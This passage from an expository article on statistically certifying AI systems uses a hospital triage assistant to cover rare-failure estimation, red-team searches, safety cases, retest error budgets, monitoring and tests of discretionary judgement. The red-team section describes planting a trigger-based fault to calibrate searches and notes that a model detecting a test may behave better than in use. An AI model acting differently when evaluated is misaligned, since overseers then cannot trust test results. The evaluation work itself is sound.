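The ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true rates, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models without this adjustment. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs because the search found no input that produced them. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method was more accurate on average, but its estimates varied more and some were far too low. When a tester checks a system against a safety limit, an estimate that is too high delays a good system, and a false zero could let a dangerous one pass.

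A second use of importance sampling keeps the prompt fixed and looks for rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. With 500 answers they could estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no failures.

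Models that look safe on a first attempt can still give these rare answers. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Even harmless rewording could change the rate for a request by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for whole answers that are orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can detect,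 but it also starts from a model's behaviour rather than a hospital's mix of callers.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. For each test prompt they measure p, the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They convert it to a score:

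ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. But the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets and came from the same source.

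The method was less accurate on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper shows that this happens when the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, or when the scores rise faster at the extreme than the straight line does.

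Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. A gentler version for the toxic prompts gave a median improvement of a factor of 3.3. This helps developers, but an outside body has to test the model that the hospital will use.

Forecasts of this kind are more useful as a warning than as an acceptance criterion. If the forecast is well above the limit, the hospital has good reason to stop and investigate before anyone is hurt. A forecast below the limit is much weaker evidence that the system meets it, because the method can miss the same unusual callers that the test missed.

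### Targeted search for failures

A skilled search can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts if it reliably finds flaws in bad systems and rarely flags good ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a search has a 90% chance of finding harm in an unsafe model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one, so one unsuccessful search has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence at a failure rate of 0.1%. Three independent unsuccessful searches would bring the likelihood ratio below the standard of 0.01.

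A search that succeeds against almost every model is far less useful. If the two chances are 90% and 85%, five unsuccessful searches provide less evidence than one unsuccessful search of the better kind. The attack success rates that testers commonly publish give only the first number.

The hospital could measure the first number by asking the vendor to plant a fault in a copy of the assistant, such as recommending a fatal dose when a caller uses a particular brand name. Suppose nine of ten search teams find it. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At the lower end, the hospital would need seven unsuccessful searches instead of three. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than in use.

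Even a perfect search for failures does not measure the failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong cases. The hospital should fix whatever the search finds, but it cannot use the number of findings in a binomial formula.

### Limiting what the system can do

The hospital can also make the worst failures less likely. It could limit the assistant's advice about medicines to a list that pharmacists have approved, and use ordinary software to block any other dose.

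Testing the assistant separately from the software that checks its doses replaces one very low failure rate with two that a tester can measure. If the assistant suggests a dangerous dose in one call in 1,000 and the software misses one in 1,000 of those, the combined rate is one in a million. Checking each part takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while checking the combined rate directly would take about three million.

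The second test has to use the kind of dangerous answers the assistant actually gives. If 5% of them avoid numbers altogether ("take the whole packet") and the software checks only for numbers, the combined rate is about 51 in a million. The hospital would then expect five dangerous recommendations a year instead of one every ten years. Both safeguards fail on the same cases, which is the problem Butler and Finelli identified.

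Restrictions also make callers wait for a nurse when they need ordinary advice about a medicine that is not on the list.

### Safety cases

No single one of these methods can support a claim of one failure in a million calls, so a provider has to combine them. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. The hospital's case might look like this:

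| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely suggests a dangerous dose | A large test with a confidence bound | The test calls may differ from real ones |
| The software blocks the suggestions that remain | A test on the assistant's real dangerous answers | Real examples are scarce |
| No common way of causing the failure remains | Independent searches, checked against a planted fault | The planted fault may be too easy |
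| Staff will notice a failure quickly | Drills and reviews of recorded calls | Someone may already have been harmed |

Lee and colleagues explain that such arguments are harder to make for AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. By contrast, engineers build an aircraft's controls to a specification and can list most of the ways they might fail. Lee and colleagues illustrate their templates with a government system that evaluates tenders, an example that provides little evidence about whether a safety case can support a claim about deaths.

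A safety case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is, because readers have no formula for combining a search result with a confidence bound. Kaur suggests that a case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its evidence jointly supports, but has not worked out how to calculate that joint support for different kinds of evidence. The hospital should therefore publish the measured bound next to the claim. After 10,000 test calls without a dangerous dose, the 95% upper bound would be about 300 in a million, and the argument for reducing that to one in a million would rest on the other evidence and the reviewer's judgement.

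## Retesting, updates and expiry

A 5% limit on false acceptance applies to a single test. Suppose an assistant fails at exactly the tolerated rate, and its vendor submits it for ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing it. The chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the vendor shows the hospital only the successful test, the hospital cannot tell it from a pass at the first attempt.

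Extending a disappointing test causes the same problem. A tester could start with the plan that allows no failures in 299 calls. If the assistant fails a call, the tester could extend the test to 473 calls with one failure allowed, then 628 with two, 773 with three and 913 with four. Each plan is sound when used alone, but an assistant that misdirects 1% of chest-pain calls has about a 12% chance of passing at one of the five stages. If the tester could extend the test indefinitely, the assistant would eventually pass.

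The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the error level among them. For example, allowing ten attempts at 0.5% each keeps the total risk of error within 5%. The outside body would also have to register every test before it starts, so that nobody can drop the failed ones.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, devised during the Second World War, allows a decision after every trial. It compares an unacceptable failure rate with an acceptable one; for requirement A, these could be 1% and 0.2%. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate divided by their probability under the acceptable rate.

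The ratio starts at 1. Each correct call multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.002, or 5. The test ends when Λ reaches one of two boundaries:

- The assistant passes if Λ ≤ α/(1 − β).
- The assistant fails if Λ ≥ (1 − α)/β.

Here α is the permitted risk of false acceptance and β is the permitted risk of false rejection. If both are 5%, the boundaries are 1/19 (about 0.053) and 19. The table shows one possible test in which the assistant misdirects the 150th and 420th callers.

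| Call | What has happened | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | No failures so far | 0.30 | Continue |
| 150 | First failure | 1.51 | Continue |
| 419 | 269 more correct calls | 0.17 | Continue |
| 420 | Second failure | 0.86 | Continue |
| 768 | 348 more correct calls | 0.0525 | Pass |

Without any failures, the assistant would have passed after 366 calls. If both failures had come within the first 36 calls, it would have failed at once.

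The method saves calls when the assistant is clearly good or clearly bad. The test takes about 570 calls on average if the true failure rate is 0.2% and about 390 if it is 1%, while the fixed plan with the same two risks always takes 913. If the rate is near 0.5%, the test takes about 800 calls on average and could take far longer. The tester should set a maximum number of calls beforehand and withhold a pass if the test reaches it.

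Wald's boundaries are approximate, and the risk of false acceptance in this example could be as high as 5.3%. Lowering the pass boundary to 1/20 guarantees a risk of at most 5%, but an assistant with no failures then needs 373 calls to pass instead of 366.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a pass or fail decision but no bound on the failure rate. A 95% confidence sequence gives a bound after every trial, and in at least 95% of repeated tests all of those bounds hold at once. The tester can therefore look at the results as often as they like and stop at any time, whereas an ordinary 95% bound has its stated coverage only at one sample size, chosen in advance.

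One way to build the sequence is to average the likelihood of the results over many possible failure rates, using weights fixed before the test. The tester then divides this average by the likelihood under one particular rate, p. If p is the true rate, the chance that the quotient ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore rule out any rate for which it has reached 20. If the weights follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and b, the upper bound u after n calls without a failure satisfies:

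(1 − u)^n = α × b/(b + n)

The choice of b affects how long the test takes. If every failure rate gets the same weight (b = 1), the bound reaches 1% only after 984 clean calls. Concentrating the weight around 0.2% (b = 500) reduces this to 351, compared with 299 for a fixed test. In the example with two failures, the test with b = 500 would pass the assistant after about 850 calls, compared with 768 for Wald's test.

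These weights resemble a Bayesian prior, but choosing them badly only lengthens the test. It cannot raise the risk of false acceptance above 5%, so a vendor has little to gain by arguing for favourable weights.

### AusClinBench and its stopping rule

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. Software checks each response for an exact match with the one correct answer. Before running any model, Epstein decided to judge the leading model by applying the three-verdict rule described earlier to its 95% interval. An inconclusive result would require more questions.

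The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Because the interval includes the 95% threshold, there is no verdict. To pass on 137 questions, a model would have to answer at least 136 correctly.

The threshold was originally 90%. Epstein raised it to 95% in September 2026, after earlier results were known, arguing that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The paper acknowledges that this made a "models fail" verdict easier to reach, and that such a verdict would have led to the project continuing. The change did not affect the outcome, because the interval also includes 90%. But with a slightly different score it could have, and readers could not then have separated the clinical reason from the influence of the earlier results.

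Epstein also points out that the rule sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the result again after each addition would raise the rule's error rate. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, its whole confidence interval would fall below 95% after about 350 questions. A confidence sequence would allow those extra questions without raising the error rate.

If the answer keys had been wrong for two of the questions the leader was marked correct on, the verdict would have changed to "models fail". Epstein had already found and corrected one outdated key. No independent clinician has yet reviewed the keys.

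The leading model's score is also biased upward, because the highest of 28 scores is likely to be partly luck. If all 28 models had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best would typically score about 95% on 137 questions. A hospital that compares several vendors should therefore choose a vendor using the first set of calls and run the acceptance test on a new set.

### What counts as a new system

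Statistically, a test result applies only to the exact configuration tested, so any update invalidates it. EU law is less strict. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using it.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amending regulation of July 2026 did not change the definition.

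As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

It can be hard to tell ordinary maintenance from a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model. The new model significantly changes the tool's accuracy, but whether this legally counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. An employer could also change the tool's risks without changing any code, by lowering the score candidates need to be shortlisted. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

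Medical-device regulation offers a model for planned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and it assesses their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

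A planned change to one system can still make another that depends on it perform worse. In another example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The first receives a routine update under a change control plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second sets its alarm thresholds from those risk scores, so it may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The triage assistant also depends on other software, for transcription, so the frozen configuration should include that software.

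For requirement A, the hospital could agree a plan with the vendor that lists the permitted updates and requires each new version to pass a test before it takes real calls. The test calls would have to be new each time, because a vendor that had seen the calls the old version failed could fix those and leave similar ones broken.

### Three error budgets for repeated retests

Testing every update brings back the problem of repeated attempts. deVadoss simulated 24 successive versions of a system, each with a 400-trial test and a tolerated failure rate of 5%. About 70% of the versions were good, with a failure rate of 2%. In the harder scenario, the rest failed exactly 5% of the time. The simulation compared three ways of setting the error level for each retest:

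- **Halving** starts at 2.5% and halves the level at every retest, so the total can never exceed 5%.
- **Fixed reset** uses 5% every time.
- **Alpha-investing** treats the error level as money. The provider stakes part of its budget on each test, earns more after a pass and loses slightly more than its stake otherwise.

| Error budget | What it limits to 5% | Good versions that passed | Sequences with at least one false acceptance |
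|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | The chance of any false acceptance across all retests | 21% | 1% |
| Fixed reset | The chance of false acceptance in each test | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | Roughly the share of passes that are false | 92% | 34% |

Halving gives the strongest protection, but it soon rejects almost everything. By the fifteenth retest it allows only two failures in 400 trials, while a good version averages eight. With the hospital's 913-call test, no result could pass from the ninth retest onwards.

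Alpha-investing did slightly worse than fixed reset in both columns of results, but its guarantee does not depend on how many of the submitted versions are good. If a vendor submitted 24 versions that all failed exactly 5% of the time, fixed reset would have an almost 60% chance of passing at least one and would never become stricter. Under alpha-investing, the vendor would use up its budget. In an easier scenario, with bad versions that failed 8% of the time, all three methods almost never accepted one.

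deVadoss treats the choice as a policy judgement, but the share of false passes seems a poor measure for the triage line. Callers who reach a bad version in March gain nothing from the good versions that served others in January and February.

Halving the error level also has a large drawback partly because the sample stays at 400. A larger sample can compensate for a stricter error level. The hospital could allow at most four updates a year and test each at 1.25%, which limits the chance of any false acceptance during the year to 5%. Each test would then need about 1,270 calls instead of 913 to give a good assistant the same chance of passing.

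A vendor could evade any of these budgets by registering each version as a separate product. To prevent this, deVadoss suggests that regulators set one budget for the whole firm. The firm can divide it among its products as it likes, and the overall limit still holds as long as the division is fixed in advance.

### Alarms and the delay before them

A system can get worse without an update, for example because different people start to call. The hospital therefore needs to monitor the assistant between tests.

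In a second simulation, deVadoss ran 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each, with a 2% failure rate that rose halfway through. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, on average 55 tasks after the rise. When it rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in 45% of the streams, on average 490 tasks after the rise. On a line that takes 2,000 chest-pain calls a year, those delays would be about ten days and three months.

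These delays assume that someone grades every task correctly and immediately. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, found that this is often unrealistic. One of those papers notes that correct labels after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the hospital's graders are a month behind, every alarm comes a month later. User complaints are a weak substitute. One workshop participant warned that mostly unhappy people respond to requests for feedback, and a caller who was given an appointment instead of an ambulance may not know that anything went wrong.

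Workshop participants also asked for thresholds that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test any monitoring method, so their report shows that practitioners lack procedures but doesn't identify the best one. Before opening the line, the hospital should at least decide how many failures will raise an alarm, who will receive it and what will happen to the next caller.

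### Expiry and the cost of a fallback

An expiry date protects callers against changes too small for the monitor to detect. Under the conformance claim described earlier, the result for the triage assistant would lapse after 2,000 chest-pain calls even if there had been no alarm. deVadoss proposes that running a system after its expiry date, or after an alarm, should count as a breach of a filed duty. A court then wouldn't have to decide whether the operator had acted reasonably.

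deVadoss contrasts this with the AI Act, which he describes as having no expiry. That is not quite right, because certificates from notified bodies under the Act last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But most uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, require only the provider's own assessment, which has no such time limit.

When a claim lapses, the fallback takes over. deVadoss shows that counting only the system's failures then gives a misleading picture. Suppose the system now fails at rate p₁, the fallback fails at a lower rate p_f, and using the fallback costs f for each task, measured in units of the harm from one failure. Withdrawing the system lowers the total loss only if:

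f < p₁ − p_f

In the simulation with a 20% failure rate, the fallback failed 1% of the time, so withdrawal was worthwhile only if the penalty for each use of the fallback was below 0.19 failures. Monitoring with withdrawal cut the average number of failures per stream from 219.9 to 40.6, which would look like a large improvement to a regulator who counted only failures. But with a penalty of 0.20, it raised the total loss from 219.9 to 229.4.

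The hospital's fallback is to have nurses take the calls, which makes everyone wait longer. Suppose the assistant deteriorates until it misdirects 5% of callers with chest pain, while the nurses misdirect 3%. Switching to the nurses would prevent one misdirection for every 50 chest-pain calls. The line takes 2,500 calls in total for every 50 about chest pain. If all 2,500 callers then have a long wait, withdrawing the assistant is worthwhile only if one misdirected chest-pain call is more than 2,500 times as bad as one long wait. The hospital cannot make this comparison if it records only the assistant's mistakes. Rao and colleagues list indirect costs, including human labour, among the things that organisations often fail to track.

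deVadoss also assumes that the fallback fails less often than the deteriorated system, which may be false here. If the assistant's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, it breaks the hospital's 1% limit but is still better than the nurses' 3%. Withdrawing it would send more callers with chest pain to the wrong place and make everyone wait longer.

A better first fallback would be the last version of the assistant that passed its test, if the vendor can keep it available. This would help if an update had caused the problem, but not if the callers had changed. In that case, the hospital could keep the assistant running while nurses listened to its calls, and hand the line over to the nurses only if the assistant failed more often than they did.

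## What a pass can certify about discretionary behaviour

Under Requirement B, the assistant must decide whether a distressed caller needs a booking, other help or a nurse. The hospital leaves this decision to the assistant because a fixed rule, such as fetching a nurse whenever a caller cries, would send nurses to people who cry easily and miss people who go quiet.

Discretion begins where the stated principles no longer settle the answer. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, draw on legal theory about judges and distinguish three situations in which someone has to choose between two responses:

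- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so there is nothing to weigh.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Suppose the hospital's principles are to keep callers safe and to respect their wishes. If a caller talks about suicide and asks for a nurse, fetching one satisfies both principles. The principles conflict if a recently widowed man is crying but says he only wants to book a blood test.

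Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two sets of paired responses that developers use to train models, and found that the principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the people who had labelled the pairs chose against them 28.9% of the time in one set and 14.4% in the other. They used GPT-4o to determine which response each principle favoured, so some of these apparent disagreements may be GPT-4o's errors.

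In the consensus cases, a tester can count wrong answers, as with requirement A. Where principles conflict, there may be no single right answer, but the tester can count three other things.

### Responses that every reviewer rejects

Nurses who disagree about the best response may still agree that some responses are unacceptable. If a caller says she can't stop thinking about harming herself and the assistant books her an appointment for next Thursday, no competent nurse would defend that response. The hospital could have three nurses review each call and count a failure only when all three reject the response. With a limit of 1%, the earlier plan of 913 calls and at most four failures applies unchanged. At three minutes per nurse per call, grading would take about 137 hours of nurses' time.

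Some evidence suggests that experts agree more at the extremes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether chatbot responses met stated medical criteria. The doctors split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, but on only 1.9% of those where the response had near-perfect marks. Part of this pattern is automatic, since doctors who all approve a response cannot have split on it. Agreement was much weaker for responses that passed less than half the time. The doctors split on 38.5% of those cases, so a tester who counts only unanimous rejections will miss some bad responses.

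The number of reviewers matters too. If 90% of nurses would reject a response, three randomly chosen nurses will all reject it 73% of the time, but ten will do so only 35% of the time. A provider could therefore make the test more lenient by adding reviewers, so the hospital should fix the number beforehand.

This criterion sets a low standard. An assistant that fetched a nurse for every distressed caller might never get a unanimous rejection, so the hospital also needs a limit on unnecessary referrals, like the one on transfers to the emergency line.

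### Agreement with a panel of experts

A more demanding criterion is how often the assistant makes the same choice as experts who hear the same calls. The experts will not always agree, so the natural benchmark is how often they agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of doctors on 82,500 grading decisions, also treats agreement between people as the realistic reference point for an automated grader. The doctors often differed over responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

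Suppose that experienced nurses agree with the panel's choice on 85% of calls, and the hospital sets a floor of 80% for the assistant. If the assistant is as good as the nurses, the number of calls needed is approximately:

n = {[z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

Here p₀ is the floor and p₁ is the assistant's true rate of agreement. For a 5% error level and an 80% chance of passing (the power), z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The required sample is 368 calls. An exact plan with 370 calls allows up to 61 disagreements.

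| True agreement with the panel | Chance of passing (370 calls, at most 61 disagreements) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 82.5% | 33% |
| 85% | 81% |
| 88% | More than 99% |

The nurses' 85% is an estimate. If it came from 370 calls, the 95% interval would run from about 81% to 88%, so a floor of 80% could be well below the nurses' true level or almost equal to it. The hospital could instead require the assistant to be no more than five points below the nurses, whatever their true level. It would then have to allow for uncertainty in both rates, which would take about 630 calls for the nurses and another 630 for the assistant if each is measured on a separate set.

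The tester also has to measure both rates in the same way. Suppose each nurse has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular of two options on every call. Two nurses will then agree with each other 82% of the time, but one nurse will agree with the majority of three others 88% of the time. An assistant that matched the majority on 85% of calls would look better than the nurses against the 82% figure and worse against the 88% figure, which is the fair comparison because it also measures agreement with a majority.

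High agreement can also be almost meaningless when one answer is very common. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, reviewers agreed on 93.7% of ratings, but nearly all the ratings were "no issue". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was close to zero:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the panel wanted a nurse for 84% of distressed callers, an assistant that always fetched one would agree with the panel 84% of the time and would usually pass the 370-call test, even though its kappa would be zero. The tester can prevent such a pass by also setting a minimum agreement rate for the calls on which the panel chose a booking or other help.

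#### Why 99% agreement would be meaningless

A strict hospital might require 99% agreement. Suppose two expert nurses choose differently on 15% of calls. The assistant must disagree with at least one of them on each of those calls, so if it agrees with the first on 99% of all calls, it must disagree with the second on at least 14%. Its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 92.5%, however good its judgement is.

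A competent nurse would fail a test that required 99% agreement with a panel's majority, because good nurses differ on some calls. An assistant could in theory pass, but only by predicting this particular panel's majority on those calls. The tester could also bring agreement up to 99% by removing every call that divided the panel, but this would remove the calls that require discretion.

Better reviewers would probably not remove much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and that excluding seven unusually strict or lenient doctors reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so the panel should hear the whole call. However, these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

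### Matched calls

An assistant can agree with experts on average and still change its answers because of irrelevant details. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of models that label text, adding an irrelevant picture changed 15.9% of the labels given by seven of the better models. Their overall agreement with human annotators did not change, so a test of agreement alone would have missed the changed labels.

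To test whether irrelevant details affect the assistant's decisions, the tester can write pairs of calls that differ in one such detail, such as the caller's name or a remark about football, and count how often the decision changes. The hard part is establishing that the detail is irrelevant. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes one method, in which a model added details to moral dilemmas and two experts checked them. After 30 cases, the experts agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

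An assistant that always gave the same answer would pass this test. The tester therefore also needs pairs in which a relevant detail should change the decision, such as a caller saying she has stopped taking her antidepressants. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports the same problem with models that judge whether a task has succeeded. A model that predicts failure almost every time scores well on failed attempts, so the test must also measure whether it accepts successful ones.

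The hospital could combine both checks by using sets of three calls: an original, a version with an irrelevant change and a version with a relevant one. The assistant passes a set if it gives the same answer to the first two and switches to the answer the experts expect for the third. An assistant that always fetched a nurse would fail every set, and one that chose at random among the three options would pass about 7% of them. Each set counts as one trial, so the binomial plans still apply.

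Some changes of answer will be due to chance. If the assistant gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two runs of the same call will differ 9.5% of the time. The tester should measure this rate by repeating some calls unchanged. Otherwise, the tester could mistake random variation for a reaction to a caller's name.

People are also swayed by irrelevant details, so requiring perfect consistency would again exceed what humans achieve. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant material made models less likely to choose helpful behaviour when it was unpleasant and more likely when it was pleasant, much as in experiments on people.

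People can disagree about whether a detail is relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then changed one feature, for example by making the person at risk a relative instead of a stranger. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule at stake. The 132 people surveyed reacted most to family ties and least to explicit benefits, while most models reacted most to explicit benefits. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but it reacted more like them to two of the three kinds of change than models with much higher agreement did. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, but it supports testing agreement with people separately from sensitivity to changes in the dilemmas.

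### How closely models follow written specifications

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. Researchers have used these specifications to test whether discretionary behaviour matches what the developers intended.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' documents, using each developer's own model as the grader. The average score was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI's later test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), has 596 prompts, each with a short rubric defining compliance for the grader. GPT-4o complied on 72%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. An acceptance test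 would need to weight its prompts by both.

The choice of grader can change the result considerably. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values. Three models then graded 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification. One flagged 48.1% as problematic, while the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and kappa across all three was 0.42.

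Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to different interpretations of the document. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader accepted the response because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The corrections for grader error described earlier need human labels as a reference, but people could disagree about this response too.

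They also found requests where the specification seemed to contradict itself, so that helping broke one principle and refusing broke another. No model can pass such a case. If 3% of the test cases were like this, no model could meet a tolerated failure rate of 1%. By contrast, when someone asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and the graders passed every response, although some suggested safe alternatives and others offered nothing.

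Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested how much the choice of grader affects scores for the same responses. Changing the grader moved one model's overall score by up to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, but barely changed the ranking of the models. The stable ranking may reassure a buyer who wants the best of several models, but it helps much less in an acceptance test, where a fixed limit decides the verdict. GPT-4o, now an old model, broke OpenAI's strictest rules in 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5% of a set of test cases, depending on the grader. With a limit of 30%, it would have passed under one grader and failed under the other two.

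Results for different developers are hard to compare. Claude Haiku broke none of Anthropic's strictest rules in 88 test cases, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160. But all the models tested, including those from unrelated companies, did better on Anthropic's document, so part of the gap arises because that document is easier to follow. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, doubts that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence would always be meaningful. He also notes that compliance with a flat ban is easier to check than how a model balances two principles.

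### Equally accurate systems that decide differently

Two systems with the same failure rate can fail different people. Suppose two assistants each agree with the nurses' panel on 85% of calls. If they never disagree with the panel on the same call, they will differ from each other on 30% of all calls. Both are likely to pass the 370-call test, and whether a particular caller reaches a nurse could then depend on which vendor the hospital chose.

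Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it by training many models of similar accuracy and comparing their decisions about one person. For a yes-or-no decision, the conflict ratio is:

conflict ratio = (number of models in the minority) / (number of models)

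The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If four of ten equally accurate models would send a caller to a nurse and six would not, the ratio is 0.4.

Researchers tested this on several data sets, including COMPAS, which concerns predictions of whether US defendants will reoffend. About 48% of the people in the data received conflicting predictions from a set of 500 models, and 52% did from a complete set of over two million. These figures count a person even if only one model disagrees with the rest, so they overstate how many decisions split the models almost evenly. The models were simple decision trees, and the share of conflicting cases could be quite different for language models.

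Annex IV of the AI Act requires technical documentation to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" or groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help meet this duty, and that a person should review cases where the ratio is high. A provider might reply that figures for groups are enough. No court has yet settled the question.

The hospital could apply the idea without training new models. It could run each distressed call through several assistants that had all passed the test, and fetch a nurse whenever they disagreed. The drawback is that nurses would be fetched more often. Agreement would not prove that the decision was right either, because the assistants might all make the same mistake.

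### What a pass leaves open

Even if the assistant meets all three criteria, it may have made the right choices for poor reasons. Suppose it fetches a nurse whenever a caller's voice shakes. If the actors in the test all play distress that way, its choices will match the panel's, but it will miss a caller who describes a plan to kill himself in a flat voice. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did extremely well on sets of ethical questions but could reverse their answers when a question was reworded without changing its moral content.

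*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that tests of whether models match human judgements may not adequately assess moral reasoning. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a 2026 paper in *Nature* reached a similar conclusion about existing tests of moral competence. Matched calls help by showing which details affect the decision. Another approach is to grade the reasoning itself, as *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) does. But a model can write a convincing explanation for an answer it reached some other way, so good explanations are only partial evidence.

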